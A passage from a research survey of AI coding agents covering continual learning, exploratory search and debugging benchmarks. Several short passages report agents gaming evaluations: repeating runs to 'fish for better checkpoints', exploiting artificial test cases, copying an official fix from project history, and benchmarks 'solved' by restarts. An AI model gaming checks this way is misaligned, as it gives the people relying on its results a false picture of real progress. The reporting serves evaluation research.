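| Full fine-tuning plus retrieval | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| A separate adapter for each repository | 64.0% | Not applicable |
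| Adapter from the hypernetwork | 66.2% | 63.8% |

The hypernetwork beat full fine-tuning by more than 12 points on new repositories, although both provided practice at completing assertions, which the original model had not had. That practice may explain some of the improvement over the original model, but the weights also seem to have gained knowledge specific to the project, or at least to its type. However, the model is tiny by current standards, and an agent would normally find the answer by opening the relevant files and running the tests.

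The adapters also went out of date as programmers changed the code. Hotsko and colleagues therefore built a version that updates its summary of the project after every commit (a saved set of changes). It scored 60.3% on tasks from the history of new repositories, 5.2 percentage points more than a single shared adapter. Updating the summary takes less computation than training again after each commit, and it helps keep the adapter current as the code changes, a problem that sequences of trivia facts don't capture.

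Fine-tuning has also helped with public libraries. In *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026), LoRA did better than changing the prompt. It raised two older models' success rates on tasks using OpenCV, an image-processing library, by 20 and 30 percentage points.

### Weights that change while the model reads

In test-time training, the model's weights change during use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a model train on the text it is reading, in batches of about 1,000 tokens. After batch *i*, the update is

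Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where ℓᵢ is the model's average loss in predicting that batch. Information from the text moves into the weights, so attention needs to cover only the most recent 8,000 tokens. The update changes feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model, each of which has a second, fixed layer beside it to protect knowledge from the original training.

Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to learn this way, so Tandon and colleagues simulate the updates during training and choose the starting weights W₀ that give the lowest loss as the updates proceed. Because the later losses depend on earlier gradient steps, the training algorithm has to calculate gradients of gradients.

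With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of text, the model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster, but it recalled details very poorly. At that length it found a hidden passkey 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention, and a long random identifier 3% of the time, compared with 64%. A model with the same short attention window and no test-time training did about as well on both tests. Compressing text into weights seems to preserve its gist but lose exact strings, and programs depend on exact strings such as function names.

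Titans and Nested Learning, two designs from Google researchers, put the memory in a dedicated module. Tandon and colleagues explain that such a module is a small network *g* inside a layer of the model. For each token, it adjusts its own weights to reduce

‖g(k; W) − v‖²

where *k* and *v* are the token's key and value. Full attention stores every key and value separately, whereas the module learns to produce the right value when it receives a similar key. Nested Learning extends the idea to several memories that update at different rates, so that some can change quickly and others slowly.

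Tandon and colleagues tested an earlier module of the same type. It predicted text slightly better than short-window attention alone but found the passkey only 1% of the time at 128,000 tokens. That result may not carry over exactly to Titans or Nested Learning, but it shows that a learned memory can be inaccurate.

These methods also don't yet provide persistent memory and are closer to a more efficient working memory. In the experiments, the model's weights were reset before each new text, so it lost whatever it had learned from the last one. Saving the updated weights between sessions would bring back the problem of forgetting. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about memory modules in general and lists lifelong memory without full retraining among the central open problems.

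### Forgetting in text and harnesses

A model can also forget what it has learned through changes to its prompt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, improved the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its previous version, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above where they started.

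The results were different when facts changed. The test used four monthly versions of Wikipedia and covered both revised and unchanged facts. GEPA learned the most revisions, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and SDFT's fell from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, improved on the revisions without the same loss, but did badly at predicting share prices, where the reward was mostly noise. These results come from only one small model, but they suggest that a method that is good at accumulating skills may be bad at replacing outdated facts, and a long-lived codebase requires both.

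Harnesses can lose abilities too. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) used methods that repeatedly rewrite an agent's harness to improve its results while the model's weights stay fixed (*Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*). On 50 bug-fixing tasks, one method raised the success rate from 82% to 94%. When the same method then adapted the harness to building new features, success on the original tasks fell to 32%. Adapting the harness to writing tests instead reduced success at bug fixing almost to zero.

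Of the tasks that newly failed, 87% involved checks that the software had added for the later type of work, such as a rule that blocked a submission unless it contained the right kind of file. A programmer can find and delete such a rule, or keep a separate harness for each type of task, but can't inspect a model's weights to find which one made an agent stop fixing bugs. Agents that store what they learn in text and code also forget, but their forgetting is easier to fix, which is an advantage for the prosaic view.

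### Practical obstacles

Storing separate weights for each customer takes little space. An adapter from Code2LoRA has about 660,000 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. Running separate weights is harder, because providers save money by processing many customers' requests together through the same weights. A customer who switches to a newer model can keep using a folder of notes but has to train a new adapter, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained with.

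Engram also needs direct access to a model's weights. Biderman says it can work with companies that keep theirs private, but that open models are easiest. A team might therefore have to choose between a weaker model that has learned its codebase and a stronger one that reads notes about it. Biderman claims that learning in weights can cut token use by a factor of 100, because the model doesn't have to search and reread. If so, the weaker model could be much cheaper to run, but the figure comes from the company itself.

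Wrong or private facts are harder to remove from weights than from notes. If a colleague saves the wrong test command in the notes, somebody can delete the line. Zhang and colleagues tried training models to stop answering questions about ten chosen subjects. With GPT-OSS-20B, Cortex was 97–100% as effective as an instruction to refuse, but the model kept only 76–83% of its performance on other questions. Most of the loss was on closely related facts. They also warn that a refusal doesn't prove the information is gone. If a company trains a model on everyone's documents, the model might repeat one to an employee who isn't allowed to open it.

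Every update also produces an untested model. One version of Cortex taught GPT-OSS-20B the household tasks as effectively as the written summaries had, but left it with 23% of its original performance on general knowledge and mathematics. Testing only the household tasks would have missed this loss. A coding agent that updated every night would need a broad set of tests after each update, covering programming, security practices and instruction following.

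These difficulties favour combining external memory with weight updates. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that keep facts in external stores, where people can inspect them, and put only stable skills into the weights. Biderman says that deciding what belongs in each is still an unsolved problem.

### What has reached products

By late 2026, fine-tuning was the only one of these methods used commercially to make lasting changes to a model's weights. Engram trains adapters for individual teams and says it is working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal software company Harvey. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has used reinforcement learning on its users' sessions to update its Composer model as often as every five hours. But all customers share Composer, so these updates are more like frequent releases than a memory of one customer's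 code. Claude Code and Codex still rely on text for memory.

A simple relative of the memory module is also in use. If the network *g* is a single matrix, the update becomes DeltaNet, the basis of the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen 3 Coder Next. These layers keep information only while the model processes a particular text. Sparse memory fine-tuning, Cortex and end-to-end test-time training are still research methods.

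In a December 2025 update quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that in 2026 AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress. He thought it might take another five to ten years for AI to learn on the job as well as a person does.

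## Exploratory problem solving: searching for a workable design

When nobody yet knows a design that will work, remembering everything about the project doesn't help much. The engineer has to explore, trying and testing alternatives to learn which approach will succeed. Newman thought the ability to explore was arguably the basic difference between shallow and deep thinking.

Besides generating ideas and splitting up the problem, a good engineer tests the riskiest part of an idea first. In Second Thoughts, Newman gives the example of a rocket designer, who should test-fire one engine before building the others or the enormous fuel tank. The engineer also has to judge whether a line of work is making progress, and abandon it if it isn't. That is hardest when every step seems to be the last one needed. For example, an engineer patches a program that fails in one special case, then finds and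 patches another, and after several rounds has an overcomplicated mess that still isn't finished.

Carrying out a known plan is different from searching for a workable design, even on a huge scale. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 agents rewrote a coding agent in Rust in two weeks, using over 200 billion tokens. The old version defined what the new one had to do. The agents worked out which parts depended on which and checked that the new version had the same features. They did have to search for ways to make it faster, but they could use benchmarks to measure whether each change had helped.

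Repeated sampling isn't exploration either, because a failed attempt doesn't change what the model tries next. A harness can ask a model for 50 solutions to the same problem and keep the best, but the model writes each one without seeing the others.

### Finding what changed in a document

Newman's main example of exploration was the Writely routine that found which part of a document had changed. His first version uploaded the whole document every few seconds, which was too slow for many connections in 2005. Programmers already had "diff" algorithms for finding the differences between two texts, but these were too complicated for the JavaScript that browsers could run at the time. Newman realised he didn't need to find every difference. People usually edit one part of a document at a time, so he could upload a single stretch of text that covered all the changes.

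Suppose a user changes "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" to "The quick grey fox leaped over the lazy dog". Newman's program compared the two versions from the beginning until they differed, at the "b" of "brown" and the "g" of "grey". It then compared them backward from the end until they differed again, at the "s" of "jumps" and the "d" of "leaped". It would upload "grey fox leaped". This included the unchanged word "fox", but it was good enough.

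The program gave the right answer but took one JavaScript step for each character, and a browser in 2005 couldn't handle even 10,000 steps quickly enough. Newman spent a few days feeling sorry for himself, because he had already written what seemed the simplest possible algorithm. Then he tried comparing 500 characters at once, which reduced 10,000 steps to 20. The browser still examined every character, but with its built-in functions, which were much faster. Newman had learned from the earlier failure that the program was slow because of the number of JavaScript steps, not the amount of text.

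The finished program used binary search to find exactly where the two versions differ. If they are 10,000 characters long, it can begin by checking whether the first 5,000 characters match. If they do, the first difference must be in the second half; otherwise, it must be in the first. Each comparison halves the range that remains, so 14 comparisons are enough to find the first difference, and another 14 find the last.

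Newman gave GPT-4 this problem in two chat sessions. In the first, he offered hints of the kind he would give a junior engineer, and the model came up with all three important ideas: working from both ends, comparing many characters at once, and binary search. It never combined them. It would work from both ends in one attempt and drop the idea in a later one. In the second session, he mostly reported what happened when he ran its code. The model sometimes compared several characters at once but never proposed binary search or working from both ends. Every program in both sessions was wrong, too slow or both.

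GPT-4 could therefore generate the right ideas, at least with help, but it failed to keep the good parts of an attempt while changing the bad ones. The problem is less useful for testing newer models because Newman's essay contains the solution, and a model trained on the essay could answer from memory.

### Methods of search

Today's models can write out long reasoning before they answer. A model can propose a design, estimate that it needs 10,000 steps, reject it and try another, and the rejected design stays in the context window where it can influence the next one. But by reasoning alone, a model can check only what it can work out from the information it already has, and an engineer has to measure some things, such as the speed of a 2005 browser.

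The simplest way to use more computation is to make many independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* at 2% and *k* at 50, all the attempts fail with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so at least one succeeds about 64% of the time. Researchers call this probability pass@k. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* warns against estimating *p* from a few attempts and putting the estimate into the formula. If the true rate is 2%, ten attempts will produce no successes 82% of the time, and the formula will then give 50 attempts no chance of success. Averaged over many ten-attempt estimates, the formula would give about 18% instead of 64%.

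An average can also hide problems that the model never solves. If *p* is 4% on half the problems and zero on the other half, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts at each problem will solve only about 44% of all the problems. More attempts can't help with the other half, because those problems need an idea the model doesn't produce.

Someone or something must also pick out the successful attempt. Suppose a verifier accepts every good solution but also wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. Of all attempts, 2% are good and accepted, while 4.9% (5% of the remaining 98%) are bad and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are good is

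0.02 / (0.02 + 0.049) ≈ 29%

With 50 attempts, the verifier will accept at least one about 97% of the time, so the harness nearly always returns a solution, but that solution is correct only 29% of the time. Making more attempts doesn't change the 29%. Raising it to 90% would require a verifier that accepts only about one in 440 bad solutions.

Tree search applies the verifier earlier. The harness has the model generate several possible first steps, scores them, continues from the most promising and returns to another if that one fails. Suppose a design requires three decisions, and the model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average. If the harness could recognise a correct decision as soon as the model made it, it would need only about 30 tries, ten for each decision. In practice, a partial design is often harder to score than a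 complete one. A pass/fail test would have rejected Newman's character-by-character program, although it needed only one more idea to work.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. The software picks a promising one, has a model change it, scores the result and adds the better programs to the population. Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied this to short pieces of code, and its successor AlphaEvolve can work on whole codebases. FunSearch ran several separate populations to avoid settling on one idea too soon, and periodically restarted the weakest from programs in the others. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solutions to about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems, and set new records on about 20%. One was the first improvement in 56 years on a well-known method for multiplying certain matrices.

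The method suits problems where a computer can score a program with little computation. One FunSearch result required two million programs and cost $800 to $1,400. Smith notes that a newer system, ShinkaEvolve, has found record solutions with as few as 150 programs.

Parallel agents search at the same time in separate context windows. Without communication, this is only a faster way to sample independently. Agents that share their results can avoid repeating each other's failures, but one agent's mistaken conclusion can also lead the others to reject a good idea. The agents that rewrote Prime Agent sent one another more than 16,000 messages.

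### Exploration compared with sampling

Smith tested whether an agent that explores does better than one that simply tries again. The agent had to write a program that finds short recurring patterns in DNA where particular proteins attach. It used GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and worked in a loop based on the scientific method. It stated a hypothesis, predicted the score, changed the program, tested it and compared the result with the prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a different way of looking at the problem.

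At first, structured exploration seemed to have succeeded. The resulting program scored 0.842 out of 1 on 132 sets of DNA data, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and was 11 times faster.

Smith then removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered. He compared ten versions, each run ten times, with the best of 15 programs that the same model wrote independently. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the independent programs. The full loop did worse, averaging about 0.80 against their 0.85, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version scored 0.89 and received only the problem, the test interface, a starting program and its own last attempt.

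Those scores came from 15 artificial test cases. On 53 sets of real data, even the best version lost its advantage. Its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.876 for the best independent program and 0.877 for the best from the full loop. In one run, the agent learned to exploit the artificial cases, and a program's score on them kept rising while its score on the real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699.

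Selection alone could cause the same harm, without a loop. In one of two collections of independent programs, the program with the highest score on the artificial cases did very badly on real data. The more programs Smith drew from that collection, the more likely he was to select this one, so a larger search can give a worse result when the verifier is imperfect.

Smith concludes that agents sample and recombine what is already in their weights and do not reason their way to anything beyond it. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that, on this task, an elaborate procedure could not replace repeated attempts. It used one model, which its developer has since replaced, and one problem with three decades of published methods. Recombining known ideas can also produce something new, as AlphaEvolve did when it set mathematical records. The experiment does not show whether training can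 widen the range of ideas a model produces.

Early in the project, the loop went through 49 runs in a row without an accepted improvement. Smith stopped it and found that the artificial test data was a poor guide to real performance, and that the harness was deleting the detailed results before the agent could read them. Until Smith stepped in, the agent had kept looking for a better program when the problem was in the test and the harness.

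### Problems without a fixed score

Many design problems have no score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Newman (2026), gave agents two such research questions. Both came from unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the original researchers graded the agents' work. One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differs from the data that a model for tabular data was built to handle.

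Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. It completed all the engineering, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But in pilot runs, the agents had committed to an approach too soon, so the researchers told them not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. This didn't solve the problem. The agent working on personalities planned to compare three methods over as many as 48 hours, but after getting a promising result from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

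The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, which resembles Newman's advice to start with the riskiest part. A rocket designer who test-fires an engine learns whether it works, but the agents' tests used small or artificial datasets that could easily miss a real effect. If a quick experiment detects a working method only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every method after one failure will discard 70% of the good ones. Because the agents started with their best ideas, they discarded those first and settled on weaker ones.

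The agents were also poor at abandoning a bad approach. In about fifteen rounds of the agents' own review process, their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started a subagent with an empty context window to try something new, but rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

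Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which spent the $3,000 budget in just over two days. It went through many hypotheses and began testing one on a larger scale only when most of the money was gone. It also failed to make an original contribution, although it did find a realistic dataset. Reluctance to spend therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, and neither model divided its effort well between finding ideas and testing them properly.

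These results come from only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. But the agents' own reviewers rejected the papers too, so the human graders' bias probably doesn't explain the outcome.

### Finding a new training method

Epoch AI gave agents a more measurable goal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they hadn't seen. The human technique, SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

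GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this improvement seemed to come from methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. When the agents stopped making progress, both repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This repeated sampling against a noisy verifier raised the score without improving the method.

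The same two models did much better in a contest to train a small language model faster. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%. A likely reason is that Epoch AI counted only new techniques, while a speed contest also rewards good use of old ones. Having a score to improve can't explain the difference, because both tests had one. The tests did differ in computing budget and room for improvement, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

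Newer models had probably read about SDPO during training but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results, even though the idea was known to work. Having the right idea was not enough, because the model still had to tell whether bad results came from a bad idea or from a good one it had not yet got working.

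### From AI research to engineering

Research is a harder test of exploration than most engineering because a research paper has to contain something new, while an engineer can often solve a problem with a textbook technique. Epoch AI's 15% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent can find a workable design. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a similar setup with an older model, Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app without human help.

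Engineers can also often test a design quickly. Newman could run his program in a browser and see that it was too slow. An agent with the same browser could do this hundreds of times a day, so if it committed to a bad design after five hours, it would soon find out. Early commitment does more damage when a quick test is a poor guide to the final result. A storage system may work well with a thousand documents and fail with a hundred million. An agent that accepted or rejected a design after a small trial would be making the same mistake as the agents that tested research ideas on tiny datasets.

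The difficulty of changing course also seems likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the need for novelty. The patch-upon-patch program that Newman described resembles a research paper that gains a caveat after every bad review. Each repair is sensible on its own, but the whole approach needs replacing. Tests may not reveal this, because the program may pass more of them after every patch.

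### Whether agents investigate

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agents explore poorly because they rely on chance and don't investigate. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so the same input always gives the same probabilities for the next token. Independent attempts and tree search change how software chooses from those probabilities, and retrieval changes the input. The paper argues that none of these methods improves the agent's understanding of its surroundings.

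The standard here comes from older research on curiosity in reinforcement learning. A curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions based on what it will learn from them, and keep what it has learned after the observations leave its context window. If nobody has given it a question, it must also choose one.

Newman's problem shows what the third requirement adds. When the character-by-character program is too slow, an agent that explores by chance writes another program. An agent that investigates considers whether the document has too many characters or the program takes too many JavaScript steps. It then uses a single instruction to compare two long texts and measures the time. A fast result rules out the first explanation and points to the solution, even though the experiment doesn't find the changed words.

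The best reply is that fixed weights don't prevent a model from learning during a task. Once the timing result is in the context window, the same weights produce different predictions about which program will be fast. Similarly, a computer's processor doesn't change when it runs a program that learns. Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that learning from context can meet the first two requirements, and they cite a system, WorldLLM, that meets all four basic requirements by revising written hypotheses without changing any weights.

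Their case therefore rests on the other two requirements, that agents choose actions to learn from them and that they retain the results. A harness can supply much of the retention with notes and records. They propose a good test of how agents choose actions, in which an agent is offered two actions of similar value for its task to see whether it prefers the more informative one, but they report no results from it. They also say that when the relevant computation might happen inside a model, researchers can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is a weaker claim than saying that agents explore by chance.

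Other experiments give evidence on both sides. In five versions of Smith's loop, the agent had to predict each program's score. Only 32% to 61% of actual scores fell within the predicted range, depending on the version, and the predictions didn't improve during a run. This fits the argument well, though results from GLM-4.7 may not hold for stronger models. Evidence against the argument comes from the agent that studied personalities for Kirgis and colleagues. It gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. An agent only sampling for a better-looking paper would have had little reason to run that experiment, although harsh automated reviews may have prompted it.

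Some apparent failures to learn come from the harness. A model can't build on a failed attempt if the harness has deleted the reasoning behind it. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC puzzles, which the model works through one action at a time. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. When the harness kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

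Newer models also seem to learn more from experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and could write down lessons between games. The models didn't improve even after 30 games. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of Epoch AI's board game test. That counts against any claim that a language model with fixed weights can't learn by exploring. But an engineer seldom gets to attempt the same problem ten times, and often has to recognise a bad design from a single unfinished attempt.

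## Debugging: finding the one true cause

Debugging is what Newman, in Second Thoughts, called a close-ended puzzle. An engineer who stops at the first plausible explanation may fix the wrong thing.

### The diagnostic loop

The engineer lists possible explanations for the bug and looks for an observation whose result depends on which one is true. The engineer then makes the observation, crosses out the explanations it contradicts, and repeats the process with the rest. If none are left, the list was missing the true cause.

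Suppose some users wait 30 seconds for a document to open. The engineer has eight equally likely explanations, four in the browser and four on the server. One possible test checks a single suspect, the database. Seven times out of eight it will clear the database and leave seven suspects. Another test records when the server finishes its part of the work, and either result eliminates four suspects. If a test has two possible results, and the first has probability *p*, the expected information in bits is

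H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The database test provides 0.54 bits (p = 1/8) and the server test provides 1 bit (p = 1/2). If an engineer can halve the list every time, finding the cause takes three tests. Checking suspects one at a time takes about 4.4 tests on average and can take seven. A test provides no information if every explanation predicts the same result, however much data it produces. To choose a good test, an engineer therefore has to work out in advance what each explanation predicts.

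### The search-index fault

Newman's overloaded search index at Google was a set of private indexes, one for each user. Whenever someone edited a document, the system wrote its words into the index of every user who could open it. The team expected little duplication because there were only 1.1 people per document on average, but the system needed about six times the planned computing power.

The following figures are invented, but they show how this could happen. Suppose there are 200 million files, and in a month the average file has 1.1 readers, two edits and 500 words. The forecast is

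200,000,000 × 1.1 × 2 × 500 = 220 billion index entries

Now add 220 files like Newman's hypothetical sign-up sheet for the company picnic, which everyone can open and everyone edits. If each has 5,000 readers, 1,000 edits and 1,000 words, they require

220 × 5,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,100 billion index entries

The total is six times the forecast, and about one file in a million causes the whole excess. These files raise the average number of readers only from 1.1 to 1.1055 and the average number of edits from 2 to about 2.001, so anyone who rechecked those averages would have found nothing wrong. The forecast failed because the same few files were extreme in all three respects, and the average of a product can then be far larger than the product of the averages.

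The team considered whether people were editing more often than expected, the 1.1 figure was wrong, the servers were less efficient than assumed, or a bug was indexing documents more often than necessary. Testing an explanation often meant adding code and waiting for it to reach the servers. At two weeks per test, six wrong guesses would take 12 weeks.

A model that thinks much faster than a person would hardly shorten those waits, but it could save months by choosing better measurements. In hindsight, it would have been useful to count the index entries written for each file and sort the files by that count. If slow servers were the cause, the counts would have been close to the forecast. More frequent editing would have raised the counts across many files, while heavily shared files would have appeared at the top of the list.

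### Reproducing, locating and repairing

Debugging can involve three separate tasks: constructing a case that reproduces the fault on demand, locating the cause, and changing the program so that a test passes. Google could have made its index work without locating the cause, by buying six times as many servers. Reproducing the overload in a small test would have required a file with thousands of readers, which nobody had a reason to create until they suspected that such files were the problem.

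Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified give credit only for the repair. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) describes an early run on that benchmark in which an agent searched the project's saved history, found the official fix and applied it. The agent had repaired the program without diagnosing the bug, and the researchers removed the history from later runs.

Tests of running services have the same weakness. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that a simple loop that keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, a benchmark from IBM, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the defect. SREGym scores diagnosis and repair separately, while several other benchmarks score only the diagnosis. None of the benchmarks in this section gives a separate score for reproducing the failure.

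### Diagnosis in running services

Many online services consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that send one another requests. When one fails, others report errors too, so the program reporting the most errors may not be the one that failed. To test whether an agent can find the cause, researchers inject a known fault and give the agent the resulting logs, measurements and records of requests.

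Current models are good at finding the cause of an isolated fault. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled 90 cases from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and ITBench. Using the Codex harness, GPT-6.1 Sol named the right component as its first answer in 87.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 86.7%. Random guessing would succeed in 5.5%.

In one case, a misconfigured inventory service stopped receiving requests. It reported no errors, but the shopping-cart service logged hundreds of refused connections. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, wrote code in Codex to compare every component before and during the fault. The cart's error rate stood out, and the model followed the refused connections to the inventory service. The whole investigation took seven commands. FoA, an agent designed specifically for diagnosis, followed a fixed procedure that never opened the logs,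 and it blamed the cart. A statistical method that looked for rising measurements ranked the collapse in inventory requests 372nd of 373.

That pattern held across the 90 cases. On three mid-tier models, harnesses that let the model direct its own investigation averaged 65–77% accuracy, while the specially designed agents averaged 16–53%. Switching from Luna to Sol, a stronger model, raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points, even though Sol examined fewer components. Telling either model to reason for longer made it examine more components but added only 2 to 4 points.

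However, Bi and colleagues excluded incidents with several faults, no detectable evidence of the fault, or pre-existing problems. This makes the answers easier to grade but removes much of what makes real incidents difficult.

Scores are lower when an agent has to name every cause and nothing else. *ITBench-AA* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives zero for an answer that misses any cause and deducts points for false causes. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May with 47%. Longer investigations were not more accurate. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored 30%. Models that kept looking tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes. In the later standings in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps but did not reach the top three.

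A correct answer can also rest on a guess. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) checked whether agents had collected the evidence needed to confirm their answers. In about 30% of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting that evidence.

SREGym lets agents probe a live system and see what their repairs do. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed 72.6% of SREGym's 90 problems, but its score fell to 62.6% when the researchers added brief, harmless disturbances. All the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for. Some found evidence of the real cause but set it aside because it didn't fit the anomaly they were pursuing. In one problem, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Claude Code and an operations agent called Stratus blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

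After a wrong diagnosis, agents in SREGym still repaired the system 22–62% of the time, depending on the agent and conditions. Some recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy that happened to work. Others saw the failure continue, formed a new hypothesis and tried again, as they should when debugging. A correct diagnosis raised the success rate to 68–89%.

*SREGym* used models from early 2026, so its scores probably understate what current models can do. The same caution applies to *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten methods on two models, one of them Kimi K2.5. It injected about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. An agent earned a third of the credit for connecting a fault's alerts to an incident, a third for then locating the cause, and a third for repairing it.

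The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, and the agents almost never completed a repair in time. Locating faults was also a serious problem, since an agent that located every fault and repaired none would have scored 67. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes and the agent could work for at most 110 seconds at a time, so a human engineer might not have repaired many either. But the test shows how much harder diagnosis becomes when the symptoms of several faults overlap. In one of the three applications, 76% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault.

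### Agents with debuggers

An interactive debugger pauses a program, shows its current values and lets the user advance one line at a time. Most coding agents use the command line instead. They insert print statements, rerun the program and read the output.

*debug-gym* (2025) was an early test of agents with access to pdb, Python's standard debugger. One version withheld pdb until the agent had tried rewriting the code five times, so that it could fix easy bugs without the debugger. Magnuson and colleagues report that even the strongest models tested used the debugger poorly.

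Magnuson and colleagues compared the two approaches on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent had a command line and the other had pdb. The only other difference was that the pdb agent had to use the debugger before editing. They ran each agent three times with each of two open models.

| Model | One attempt with the command line | One attempt with pdb | Two attempts with the command line | One attempt with each |
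|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% |

In a single comparison, the pdb agent seemed to solve some bugs that the command-line agent could not. Most of that advantage disappeared over repeated runs, and a second attempt with the command line helped more than an attempt with pdb. Giving an agent both tools did not help either.

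A likely reason is that printing values already gives an agent most of what it needs, especially when a test takes seconds to run. A debugger makes it easier to inspect a value but doesn't identify which value would tell two explanations apart. The models may also have had much more practice with the command line than with debuggers. Magnuson and colleagues cite *SWE-PDB*, in which training improved both debugger use and the repair rate. They also cite *Debug2Fix*, in which a subagent dedicated to the debugger helped, but giving the tools to the main agent did not.

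We can learn little about the hardest bugs from these results, because only 22 of the 500 official fixes changed three or more files and neither model is among the strongest available.

### Repair without diagnosis

A benchmark usually can't show why a diagnosis failed, because nobody knows what every alternative test would have revealed. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by simulating networks of 20 invented genes. In each network, one gene was stuck at high or low activity, or an external signal was permanently on. The agent couldn't see the connections, but it could raise, lower or block genes, switch signals on and observe three traits of the simulated organism. It had to name the fault, then propose an intervention to restore the healthy traits.

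Seven models attempted 60 networks each, for 420 sessions in total. On 20 networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both restored the healthy traits every time, but Opus scored only 55% on diagnosis and Sonnet 35%. An agent could often compensate for the fault by changing a different gene further along the same chain of effects.

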